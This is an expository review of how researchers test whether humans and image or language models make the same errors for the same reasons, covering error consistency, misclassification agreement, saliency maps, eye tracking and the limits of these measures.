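# Whether a model and a human who make the same error reason in the same way

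## What it means to make the same error for the same reason

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of several classes. Classifiers and people sometimes make the same mistakes on the same material. Researchers in psychology, machine learning and medicine study these shared mistakes because they might show whether a person and a machine reach their answers in the same way.

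A hypothetical case shows why it is hard to infer shared reasoning from a shared error. A radiologist and a model both mistake a benign shadow on the same chest X-ray for a tumour. The radiologist relies on the shadow's round shape and ragged edge, while the model relies on a small mark that one hospital's scanner leaves in the corner of every image. That hospital treats many cancer patients, so the mark often appeared with tumours in the model's training data. The mark is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when conditions change.

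It is easy to run three claims together here:

1. Both were wrong on this input, which makes it a shared error.
2. Both gave the same wrong answer.
3. Both used the same strategy, meaning the procedure by which a decision maker gets from input to answer.

The radiologist and the model reached the same wrong answer using different strategies, but nobody could tell that from their two reports alone.

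The more answers there are to choose from, the more ways two parties can both be wrong without giving the same answer. If the only choices are "tumour" and "no tumour", two readers who are both wrong must have given the same answer. If "infection" and "scar" are also choices, they can give different wrong answers. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, imagine two systems of almost equal accuracy, one of which mistakes bears for cats while the other mistakes bears for books. Error consistency, a widely used statistic, would not capture that difference because it uses only whether each party was right or wrong on each trial.

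Xu and colleagues also compare classifiers to students in a multiple-choice exam. Two students who keep picking the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding of the course, but the questions may also be ambiguous. Similarly, if a shadow on an X-ray would fool almost any reader, misreading it reveals little about how a particular reader works. Shared errors are still better evidence than shared successes, because when two readers are both right, the truth of the answer is enough to explain why they agree.

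### Same output, different steps

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use two sorting programs to explain how different strategies can give the same answers. Quicksort picks one item from a list, puts smaller items on one side and larger ones on the other, and repeats this within each side. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and merges the sorted halves. Both programs turn the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, and they agree on every other list of numbers too. In the paper's terms, they use different strategies to implement the same decision rule, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs. A program that shuffles the list at random will usually return something else.

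Geirhos and colleagues conclude that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. Two parties that follow the same procedure should err on the same inputs, so if their errors overlap no more than chance, they probably follow different procedures. Greater overlap does not establish that they follow the same one.

Sharing a strategy guarantees the same errors only if the strategy returns the same output every time, as a sorting program does. People get tired and lose their place. Cognitive scientists therefore separate competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, how that capacity is expressed on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models, whose answers can depend on the format of the prompt or on limits on the output. Two parties with the same competence can therefore make different errors, so low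 overlap between their errors is good evidence that their strategies differ, but not proof.

Different procedures can produce the same wrong answer, and *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from human errors. The study used puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. For each wrong grid a person produced, a language model proposed small edits to a program for the correct rule, and the researchers kept an edited program only if it reproduced the wrong grid exactly. They found such programs for about half of the human errors. The median for those errors was two distinct programs, and a quarter had four or more. In one case, the correct program looks up the least common colour. One faulty program uses a fixed colour instead, and another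 also changes how objects are selected, but both produce the grid the participant drew. These two programs are similar, so the count may overstate how many different ideas could lead to an answer. The researchers also compared human and model errors on 56 puzzles that each group sometimes failed, but they compared the groups as a whole and did not pair a person with a model that gave the same wrong answer.

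### Levels of sameness

"The same reasoning" could mean at least four things. In the weakest sense, the radiologist and the model used the same evidence, such as the outline of the shadow. In a stronger sense, they also weighed the evidence alike, so that both gave the outline more weight than the shadow's position. In a third sense, they also went through the same intermediate steps, such as finding the shadow, comparing it with the other lung and ruling out a blood vessel. In the fourth, the same physical mechanism also carried out those steps, which is impossible for a brain and a computer chip.

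As Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) recount in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function from inputs to outputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. In the vision scientist David Marr's terms, weakly equivalent systems share what they compute, and strongly equivalent systems also share how they compute it. A single shared error is not enough for even weak equivalence, which requires the systems to agree on all inputs.

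Richardson and colleagues consider Pylyshyn's strong standard too demanding for comparing brains with computers. They propose comparing the two on seven features of a problem-solving process, including trial and revision and the handling of uncertainty. Their argument is conceptual, and they examine no shared errors. The features suit months of work on a proof better than one look at an X-ray, so the four levels above are more useful for a classification.

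Researchers usually compare only the model's and the human's responses, which tests none of the four levels. The next step, before any other comparison, is to test whether both used the same evidence. Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, point to a network that recognises horses by a watermark that happens to appear on the horse pictures in its image collection. A person and that network can both answer "horse", but comparing their later processing would compare how the person handles horses with how the network handles watermarks. Daube and colleagues add that two people can also behave alike in a task while relying on different features.

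Even this modest level is hard to establish. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) asked people and an image network, ResNet-50, to tell images containing a closed outline from images in which the outline stayed open. People scored about 88 percent and the network 99.95 percent. But the network fell close to chance when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines, so its high score does not show that it had learned what a closed outline is, or that it followed the line around as people are thought to do.

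They then trained a second network that could use only small patches of the image, 33 pixels square. It still reached almost 90 percent, often by detecting the loose end of a short line, so it is possible to do well at the task without following the outline. ResNet-50 apparently didn't rely much on loose ends, because it could still handle images that hid them, while the second network could not. The researchers had ruled out an attractive explanation of ResNet-50's strategy without finding the right one. They studied success rates and responses to altered images, not errors that people and the network shared.

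### Explanations of a decision

If answers underdetermine strategies, the obvious next move is to ask for an explanation of each answer. Three methods recur in the literature.

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input is estimated to have contributed to a model's output, usually as a heat map laid over the image or text. For the invented X-ray, an accurate map would highlight the scanner mark and not the shadow. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats such maps as claims that a researcher can check. One check, called erasure, is to delete parts of the input and see whether the model's decision changes. It should change when the parts the map ranks highest are deleted, but not when the lowest-ranked parts are. These maps rest on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is often doubtful.

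A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would have received a different answer. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, though several different changes may each have been enough. Wachter and colleagues recommend the method partly because it does not require anyone to understand the model's internal logic. It describes how the decision depends on outside facts, so it is useful for finding out which evidence mattered but nearly useless for finding out how the model got from that evidence to its answer.

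A human rationale is the words, regions or reasons that a person marks or states as the grounds for an answer. What people mark depends on what the researcher asks. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, compares two studies of sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. One asked for the most important words for telling someone to see a film, and the other for all words that reflect the sentiment. Tan also observes that marked evidence is not an explanation by itself, since it leaves out how the evidence leads to the answer. Tan cites Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who found that verbal reports of mental processes can be highly inaccurate, and later research on admissions decisions, in which people can cite legitimate information to justify a preference based on race.

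All three methods raise the same worry, which can be described using two terms from Jacovi and Goldberg. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat-maps highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with these maps, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of a mistake, but none of the maps would reflect how the system made its decisions. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation can measure only its plausibility.

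*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often score plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble the ones people have marked. When a model and a person make the same error, a high score is evidence that they reasoned alike only if the model's highlights accurately show what the model relied on and the person's highlights accurately show what the person relied on. A high score doesn't establish either condition.

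Faithfulness is also hard to test directly. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rest on several assumptions, including that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They leave open whether this is true, but Quicksort and Mergesort are a counterexample, since both return the same sorted list of numbers through different steps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with researchers still relying on proxies that each make their own assumptions, and with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

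### What a direct test needs

A study would have to meet four requirements to show that a person and a model made the same error for the same reason.

The model's and the human's errors have to be independent. A radiologist who sees the model's report before reading the X-ray may adopt it. Training can also make the errors dependent. Centaur, a language model that its developers trained further on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments, predicts people's choices very well. Richardson and colleagues report that it often still fits those choices when the task instructions are missing or misleading, so it has probably learned the pattern of the answers without using what the instructions mean. Smaller precautions include shuffling the order of the images for each participant, which Geirhos and colleagues recommend because people who all tire towards the end will make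 errors on the same late images. LeGris and colleagues compared models only with people's first attempts, since later attempts came after feedback.

The model and the human must each explain their own decision, and researchers must obtain both explanations by comparable means. Many collections of human rationales record why people chose the correct label, so researchers cannot use them to explain why anyone chose a wrong one. Conditions are often unequal too. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions comparisons in which people get instructions and practice trials but the model gets neither. Conditions were more equal in *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), where 100 people and three AI agents did the same 30 cognitive tasks through the same browser pages, though the study compared behaviour in general and not shared errors.

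Daube and colleagues came closer to comparing explanations. They generated faces whose shape and texture they controlled exactly and had 14 people rate how much the faces resembled four colleagues. They then used the same method to work out which features drove each person's ratings and which drove the networks' predictions of them. But a similarity rating cannot be wrong, so the study had no errors to compare, and the researchers had already fitted the networks' predictions to the ratings.

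The standard for comparing a model's reasons with a human's has to be how closely two humans' reasons match. Two radiologists who make the same mistake may have different reasons for it, and it would be odd to require a closer match between a radiologist and a model. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) argues that comparisons of models with brains should likewise measure similarity against the variation between individuals. That variation can be large. In the face study, the best networks predicted a person's ratings better than other participants' ratings did.

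Finally, altering the supposed cue has to change both answers. If the radiologist and the model both called the shadow a tumour because of its ragged edge, smoothing the edge should lead both to call it benign. In the invented case, smoothing the edge would change only the radiologist's answer, and erasing the scanner mark would change only the model's. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a radiologist or model with two sufficient cues will give the same answer after losing one of them. If both answers changed on the same input they originally got wrong, that would be strong evidence that they relied on the same cue. It would not show whether they gave the cue the same weight or took the same steps from there.

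## How often errors coincide, and what the overlap shows

A researcher who has nothing but the answers of a person and a model can still count how often both go wrong on the same input. The count means little by itself, because two parties who each make many errors will often err together by accident. Suppose a person and a model classify the same 100 photographs, with these results:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
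|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 62 | 18 |
| **Human wrong** | 8 | 12 |

The person is wrong on 20 percent of the photographs and the model on 30 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6 photographs (20 percent of 30 percent). They share 12 errors, twice that number.

### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues turn this comparison into a single number, error consistency. They took the formula, Cohen's kappa, from the social sciences, where it measures how far two people agree when they rate the same things. The calculation starts with observed agreement, the share of photographs on which both parties are right or both are wrong:

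observed = (62 + 12) / 100 = 0.74

Next comes the agreement to expect from two parties who have the same accuracies but whose errors are independent. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂):

chance = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

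kappa = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.12 / 0.38 = 0.32

A kappa of 1 means that the model and the human are always right together and wrong together. A kappa of 0 means that their errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a negative value means that each tends to succeed where the other fails. The correction for chance matters most at high accuracy. If a model and a human are each right on 95 percent of inputs, they will agree on more than 90 percent of them even if their errors are unrelated.

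### The same wrong answer

As the example of the misclassified bears showed, error consistency ignores which wrong answer each party gave. Xu and colleagues therefore propose misclassification agreement, which uses kappa to compare the wrong classes the two parties chose, counting only the shared errors.

Say that all 12 shared errors in the example are photographs of wolves, and that each party called every one of them either a dog or a fox:

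| | Model: dog | Model: fox |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: dog** | 6 | 2 |
| **Human: fox** | 1 | 3 |

The person and the model gave the same wrong answer on 9 of the 12, so observed agreement is 0.75. The person chose "dog" 8 times and "fox" 4 times, and the model chose "dog" 7 times and "fox" 5 times. Chance agreement is therefore (8/12 × 7/12) + (4/12 × 5/12) = 0.53, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.47. They chose the same wrong animal more often than their general preference for "dog" would explain.

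However, this calculation uses only 12 of the 100 photographs. A rough 95 percent interval around 0.47 therefore runs from about zero to about one, which makes a value like this too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. Even fewer photographs remain when the models and people make fewer errors.

Misclassification agreement is also misleading when there are few classes. With two classes, there is only one wrong answer for each input, so shared errors always match, and the formula gives 1 for any pair of parties whose shared errors include both classes. With three equally common classes, two parties who pick at random between the wrong ones still score 0.25, because the formula pools inputs with different correct answers and doesn't account for neither party having chosen the correct class on a shared error. With 16 classes, the usual number in the experiments below, random picking scores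 only 0.004.

A second measure from the same paper, class-level error similarity, does not need the two parties to see the same inputs. For each true class, it compares what proportion of each party's errors went to each wrong class. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how much the two sets of proportions differ, and is zero when they are identical. Adding up the divergences across classes, with more weight for classes that produced more errors, gives a distance D, and the similarity is 1 / (1 + D).

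If a person misread 20 photographs of wolves, 14 as dogs and 6 as foxes, and a model misread 30 others, 21 as dogs and 9 as foxes, the distance for wolves would be almost zero. The measure needs only the counts of each kind of error, so it is useful for old studies that published only a table of which classes were confused with which. But similarity can be high without a single shared error, so it is weaker evidence about any particular mistake.

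### Overlap and internal similarity

Overlapping errors would be better evidence of shared reasoning if systems that had them were also similar internally. Xu and colleagues tested this on pairs of neural networks, whose internal activity researchers can read directly. They used 14 sets of distorted photographs, a set of natural photographs that image networks often misclassify, and two sets of cooking videos. For each pair of networks, they computed the three error measures and several measures of internal similarity. The best known of these, centred kernel alignment, tests whether two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar.

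Within a dataset, the error measures and the internal measures mostly rose and fell together, with rank correlations that Xu and colleagues call "strong, or very strong". Misclassification agreement correlated more closely with internal similarity than class-level error similarity did. The correlations weakened when the researchers pooled datasets, and weakened most for the distorted photographs.

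The error measures also missed some real differences between networks. Misclassification agreement detected that a network called Inception differed internally from others of its general type, but error consistency mostly did not. Neither measure clearly separated networks of one type from much larger networks of another, although comparing their internal activity did.

This analysis compared networks only with other networks. The researchers had no brain recordings from the people who classified the distorted photographs, and they say more work is needed before anyone uses error overlap as a stand-in for internal similarity between people and machines. The image networks had all learned from the same large collection, ImageNet, so common training could have produced both the similar internals and the similar errors. The result may not extend to a person and a network, which have much less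 in common.

### The first measurements

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that the errors of image networks overlapped with people's errors hardly more than would be expected by chance. They reanalysed experiments in which people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. In the largest experiment, ten people each classified 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

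| Pair | Error consistency | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 0.331 | 1,280 shape-texture mixtures |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 | 1,280 shape-texture mixtures |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 | 1,280 shape-texture mixtures |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 | 1,280 shape-texture mixtures |
| DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18 | 0.793 | 160 line drawings |

CORnet-S was modelled on the brain, with feedback connections that ordinary image networks lack, and its developers had described it as the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. Surprisingly, its errors overlapped with people's no more than ResNet-50's did, and slightly less than those of AlexNet, a 2012 network with an overlap score of 0.080. Even the two people whose errors were least alike matched each other better than CORnet-S matched any person.

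Geirhos and colleagues concluded from this that people and these networks very likely use different strategies, and that the networks use fairly similar strategies to one another, despite large differences in how their layers are arranged. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger, because low overlap counts against a shared strategy more than high overlap counts in favour of one. The networks had also all trained on ImageNet, which could make them fail on the same unusual pictures even if their strategies differed.

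The results varied with the type of picture. On black silhouettes, networks that were more accurate on ImageNet had errors that overlapped more with people's. On ordinary photographs, the more accurate networks had errors that overlapped less, but only two people took part in that experiment, and people and networks alike were right about 96 percent of the time, which leaves few errors to compare.

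*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, a 2021 follow-up by Geirhos and others, extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 kinds of altered picture. A version of CLIP, which had learned from pictures paired with captions, made the errors closest to people's. The study's data became a standard benchmark, and many later results reuse its human answers, so separate reports that people agree with each other more than with models are often based on the same few people.

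### What a kappa of 0.3 means

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more concrete interpretation. Imagine that on each trial, with probability c, a second classifier copies the first one's result, whether right or wrong. Otherwise it answers independently, with the same accuracy as the first. The two will then agree on every copied trial and, on the remaining trials, as often as chance dictates:

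observed = c + (1 − c) × chance

Suppose one party copies the other's result on a fraction c of trials, and the two otherwise agree only by chance. If they are equally accurate, chance cancels out of the formula for kappa, and kappa equals c. A kappa of 0.3 therefore means they overlap as much as if one had copied the other's result on 30 percent of trials. Neither party actually copies in these experiments, and the comparison describes the amount of overlap without explaining its cause.

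When the model and the person differ in accuracy, kappa depends on both the copying probability and the gap in accuracy. In the example with 100 photographs, to produce the same table, with its kappa of 0.32, the model would have to copy the person on 37.5 percent of trials, but the person would have to copy the model on only 28.6 percent.

Unequal accuracy also limits how high kappa can be. The model in the example makes 30 errors and the person 20, so on at least 10 photographs one is right and the other wrong. Observed agreement therefore can't exceed 0.90, and kappa can't exceed 0.74. For the silhouettes in the 2020 study, people averaged 75 percent accuracy and networks 54 percent, which limits kappa to 0.56 even if people err only on silhouettes that the networks also get wrong. If only one party makes errors, kappa is zero.

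People usually have similar accuracies, so kappas between people can go higher than those between people and models, which complicates the central finding. A model much more accurate than people may also score as less human-like simply because it makes fewer errors. Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right about half the time, because kappa then equals the copying probability whatever the model's accuracy.

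The other problem is noise. Klein and colleagues measured it by bootstrapping. They drew trials at random from the data, with repeats allowed, and recomputed kappa, doing this thousands of times to see how much the result varied. In simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95 percent interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, which is roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. Each condition in that study had between 160 and 640 images. For the 100 photographs above, a rough interval would run from 0.1 to 0.5.

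They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per classifier, at an accuracy of around 75 percent and no higher than 90. This conflicts with their other recommendation, that people be right on half of the images. The higher accuracy helps keep participants motivated, while the lower one makes kappa easier to interpret.

When Klein and colleagues applied the bootstrap to the 2021 data, the main conclusion held that people's errors overlap more with other people's than with any model's. Most of the finer distinctions between models did not hold, and every model's confidence interval overlapped with its neighbour's in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and includes the same error data, the CLIP model stayed in first place, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. The bootstrap accounts for noise but not for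 unequal accuracy, so it can't show how much of the remaining gap is due to accuracy alone.

### Results since 2025

Models have since caught up with people in accuracy on distorted pictures, but their errors have not clearly become more human. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new test because the traditional distortions, blur and noise, are now common in the web images that models learn from. The test uses six stranger distortions, including one that rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs with matching colours and one that covers it with hundreds of geometric shapes. In a laboratory, 19 people classified 11,400 of these pictures into 16 categories, and 58 vision models did the same task.

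The average person was right on 47 percent of the pictures and the best person on 55 percent. The most accurate model in the published results reached 67.5 percent, while two general-purpose assistants from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, reached 54 and 50 percent on a subset of the pictures. One part of the paper gives the range of error consistency between models and people as 0.15 to 0.45, and another part gives it as 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues note that this is about what the 2021 study found for older models, and conclude that newer models are more accurate but no more human-like.

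The kappas are weak support for that conclusion, though it may be right. Each person saw different pictures, so each picture has only one human answer, and we can't compute how well two people would agree. Without that baseline, a kappa of 0.4 could be far below human agreement or close to it. Differences in accuracy also limit kappa, which can reach only about 0.6 over the whole test for the average person and the most accurate model.

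Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, do have a human baseline, because they reused the 2021 data, in which several people saw the same pictures. They criticize earlier work for averaging over distortions of very different severity. For 65 conditions, each a type of distortion at a given strength, they measured how far human accuracy fell compared with undistorted pictures. They then sorted the conditions into four groups, from those that barely affected people to those that reduced them to guessing.

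The models' ranking by error overlap with people depended on how severe the distortion was. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks, the older type that includes ResNet-50, had more overlap with people than vision transformers did, even though the transformers were usually more accurate on clear pictures. Under severe distortion the order reversed, and for some distortions the error consistency of convolutional networks with people fell to almost zero. CLIP and BLIP, which learned from pictures with text, stayed near the top throughout. They are much older than the assistants people now show pictures to, so we can't infer from their results how those assistants compare.

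Xu and colleagues conclude that no model comes close to the agreement between people. The evidence is clearest for error consistency and more mixed for misclassification agreement. Under moderate distortion, when a model and a person failed on the same picture, several models chose the same wrong category as the person nearly as often as another person would have. Each condition had only four participants, and Klein and colleagues' point about small differences between models applies here too.

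### Hard images and wrong labels

Some images are hard for everyone, and this alone can produce a substantial kappa. Suppose a person and a model each get 90 percent right on the easy half of a test and 30 percent right on the hard half, and that their errors are independent within each half. Both have an overall accuracy of 60 percent, so chance agreement, as calculated for kappa, is 52 percent. But they agree on 82 percent of the easy images and 58 percent of the hard ones, which averages 70 percent. Kappa is therefore 0.375, even though the only thing their errors have in common is that both make more of them on the hard images.

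In LAION-C, Li and colleagues applied each distortion at five strengths, chosen so that performance ranged from nearly perfect to guessing, and they describe comparing each model with the full list of human answers. If they pooled the strengths, the mixture of easy and hard pictures may account for much of the reported range. Grouping pictures by difficulty, as Xu and colleagues did in 2026, reduces this effect, though pictures with the same distortion still differ in difficulty.

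Some images are too distorted for anyone to classify. Li and colleagues checked for these by retraining a model on about 336,000 pictures with the same distortions. Its accuracy on the mosaics rose from 45 to 81 percent, so most of those pictures still contained enough information to be classified. On photographs covered with the largest number of small stickers, it reached only 14 percent, while guessing would get 6 percent.

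The wrong answers that people and models choose help to identify illegible pictures, because on those their answers should scatter over the wrong categories. In their earlier paper, Xu and colleagues found many pairs with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, mostly on heavily distorted pictures. They suspect that the errors overlapped because the test lacked pictures that only one party could recognise. But choosing the same wrong answer does not prove a shared strategy either, because a picture can also be misleading. In their 2026 paper, Xu and colleagues use the term "false lead" for a moderate distortion that hides an object's true category and makes it look like a specific other one. For example, a blurred wolf may look like a dog to any person or model that can recognise dogs.

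Difficulty can't fully explain how much errors overlap, though. If each image were equally hard for everyone, a model as accurate as a person should overlap with people as much as they overlap with each other. Models mostly overlap less than that, and any part of the gap that isn't due to unequal accuracy must arise because different images are hard for them. How hard an image is therefore depends partly on strategy. A photograph of a horse with its head behind a tree is hard for anyone who recognises horses by their heads but easy for anyone who recognises them by their legs. When two parties find the same images hard, they may share a strategy, or the images may be so poor that any strategy would fail on them, and kappa is the same in both cases.

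Overlap can also come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 5 of 100 photographs have the wrong label, and a person and a model both correctly name what those 5 show. On the other 95, each is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the other. About 6 photographs will then be scored as shared errors, but 5 of those are correct answers marked wrong, and they raise kappa from zero to 0.31. Misclassification agreement also rises, because the person and the model gave the same answer on each of the 5.

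In this example, mislabelled photographs make up 5 percent of the test but more than 80 percent of the shared errors. Researchers studying shared errors should therefore start by checking the labels of those inputs. Ambiguous images cause a similar problem. If a photograph shows a dog on a chair and the label is "chair", a model and a human who answer "dog" are both marked wrong for a reasonable answer. Li and colleagues checked their photographs by hand and removed any that contained an object from another category.

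### What overlap does to a second check

For someone deciding whether a person can catch a model's mistakes, the size of the overlap matters even if its cause is unknown. Suppose each has an error rate of q. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong with probability q². The copying model of Klein and colleagues gives the correction. The first party errs with probability q, and the second then errs either because it copies, with probability kappa, or because it answers independently and errs anyway, with probability (1 − kappa) × q. Multiplying this out gives:

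both wrong = q² + kappa × q(1 − q)

If the model and a person each err on 10 percent of cases (q = 0.10) and kappa is 0.3, both err on 0.010 + 0.027, or 3.7 percent, of cases, compared with 1 percent if their errors were independent. A person who checks the model's work by answering each case alone would therefore also be wrong on 37 percent of the model's errors, rather than 10 percent. The same calculation applies in hospitals where two readers examine every scan.

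When the error rates differ, the probability that both are wrong is the product of the two rates plus half of kappa × (1 − chance agreement). For the 100 photographs, that is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, which matches the 12 shared errors in the table. In 3 of the 12, the person and the model gave different wrong answers, and the disagreement would prompt someone to look again. The other 9 would be accepted as correct because the answers matched. In a task with only two possible answers, every shared error would be accepted, since both wrong answers would be the same.

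By this formula, a second model can be a much worse check on a model than a person is. If each had an error rate of 10 percent, CORnet-S and ResNet-50, with a kappa of 0.711, would both fail on 7.4 percent of inputs, while ResNet-50 and a person, with a kappa of 0.068, would both fail on 1.6 percent. The kappas come from unusual pictures and would be different on other inputs, so these figures only illustrate the size of the effect. Geirhos and colleagues similarly note that combining several networks by vote helps less when they all fail on the same inputs.

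The same concern now applies to language models that check other language models. Goel and others proposed a variant of error consistency for this in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). As Klein and colleagues describe it, the variant compares the models' actual answers, so it distinguishes two models that give the same wrong answer from two that give different wrong answers. It also adjusts chance agreement for each model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues say their warnings about noise apply to this variant too.

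The joint-error formula holds whatever caused the overlap, but only for inputs like those used to measure kappa. Predicting the overlap under different conditions requires knowing its cause. In the 2026 study by Xu and colleagues, the errors of convolutional networks overlapped fairly well with people's under moderate distortion but, for some distortions, hardly at all once the pictures got worse. The researchers suggest this may be because texture and shape usually go together in a photograph, so a network that relies on texture can fail on the same pictures as a person who relies on shape, until a distortion damages one cue more than the other.

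## Comparing saliency maps with where people look

A person and a model may both call a wolf a dog, one because of its fur and the other because of the shape of its head. Counting their errors can't detect this difference. A more direct check is to compare the parts of the picture that each of them used. Researchers compute a saliency map for the model and record eye movements, clicks or drawings for the person. If both maps are accurate, a mismatch means that the person and the model relied on different evidence, but an accurate map is hard to get for either one.

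### Making a saliency map

Researchers who compare image networks with people have most often used a method called Grad-CAM. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers consist of filters that each respond to a certain pattern. A filter's output is a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever its pattern appears in the image. Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, applied Grad-CAM to a ResNet-152, whose last layer of filters produces 2,048 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells. The method has five steps:

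1. Choose a class, such as "dog", and take the score that the network gives it.
2. For every cell in every feature map, calculate the gradient, which is how much the score would change if the number in that cell changed slightly.
3. Average the gradients within each feature map. The result is that map's weight, and it is positive if more of the pattern raises the score for "dog".
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight, set negative values to zero, and combine the maps into one grid.
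5. Stretch the grid to the size of the image.

If one filter responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to snow and has a weight of −0.2, a cell with an ear value of 4 and no snow gets 4 × 0.5 = 2. A cell with a snow value of 5 and no ears gets 5 × −0.2 = −1, which becomes zero. The map highlights the ears and leaves the snow dark, even though the snow lowered the score. The map is also coarse. Müller and colleagues used photographs 1,024 pixels wide, so each cell is about 73 pixels wide, which may be enough for a whole ear and the fur around it.

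The choice of class in the first step is crucial for studying errors. Müller and colleagues always mapped the evidence for the correct class, so if the network mistook a lighthouse for an oil rig, their map showed the evidence for "lighthouse". To explain the mistake, a researcher would have to map the evidence for "oil rig" instead.

LIME, a masking method, needs no access to the network's layers. It divides the image into patches of similar colour and makes many copies of the image with random patches hidden. It runs the network on every copy, then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula predicts the network's score by adding a fixed amount for each visible patch, and that amount is the patch's estimated importance. If the score for "dog" is typically 0.8 when the snout is visible and 0.3 when it is hidden, whatever else is hidden,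 the snout gets about 0.5. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022) used 1,000 altered copies of each image and kept the five patches that raised the score most.

LIME has its own weaknesses. A picture of a wolf with patches removed is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network may respond to the holes themselves. LIME's formula also adds up the separate effects of the patches, so it can't express a rule such as "the ears matter only when the snout is hidden".

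### What the human maps record

Eye tracking records fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one place. Müller and colleagues had 25 people sort 60 photographs into six categories: lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. They discarded fixations shorter than 180 milliseconds and turned each remaining one into a soft-edged spot, giving longer fixations more weight. They then added up the spots from everyone.

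Where people look is an imperfect record of the evidence they use. People can recognise a type of scene at a glance, without moving their eyes, so a gaze map may not show the information that decided their answer. They also tend to look at the centre of a picture, at faces, and at places where they wrongly expect to find something. In the lighthouse photographs, people looked at boats. A dark area on a gaze map is one the person may never have seen sharply, whereas the network processed the whole image, so a dark area on its saliency map is one that added little to the score.

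Müller and colleagues then asked the same people to look deliberately at whatever was most relevant, and afterward to outline it. The drawings show what people believed they had used. Most people outlined the lighthouse in lighthouse scenes, but in offices some outlined a computer screen, some the desk, and some almost the whole room. Together, the drawings covered 74 percent of the average indoor scene, compared with 18 percent for ordinary gaze.

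People can misjudge which parts of a scene they need to recognise it. *Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024), a follow-up to the Müller study, describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and others in which people ranked pieces of a scene by their importance for recognising it. They put the main object first and neglected its surroundings. New participants then needed fewer pieces to recognise the scenes when the order came from a network's saliency map instead of people's rankings, because the map's top-ranked pieces included more of the surroundings.

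*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used maps of where people clicked rather than where they looked. The maps came from two online games in which one player selects parts of a picture and a partner tries to recognise the object from those parts alone. The partner is another person in Clicktionary, which covers 200 images, and a neural network in ClickMe, which covers 196,499. The clicks record what a player thinks will help the partner recognise the object, and ClickMe players may also have learned what helps that particular network.

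Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, showed people a blurred photograph with a question about it, and had them sharpen parts of the photograph by rubbing with the mouse. The experiment had three versions. In the first, people had to find the answer themselves, and they often stopped too soon. Someone counting the players in a sports photograph might sharpen two and answer "two" without uncovering the third. In the second, people knew the correct answer and had to sharpen as little as possible while still letting another person reach it. In the third, they also saw the original photograph.

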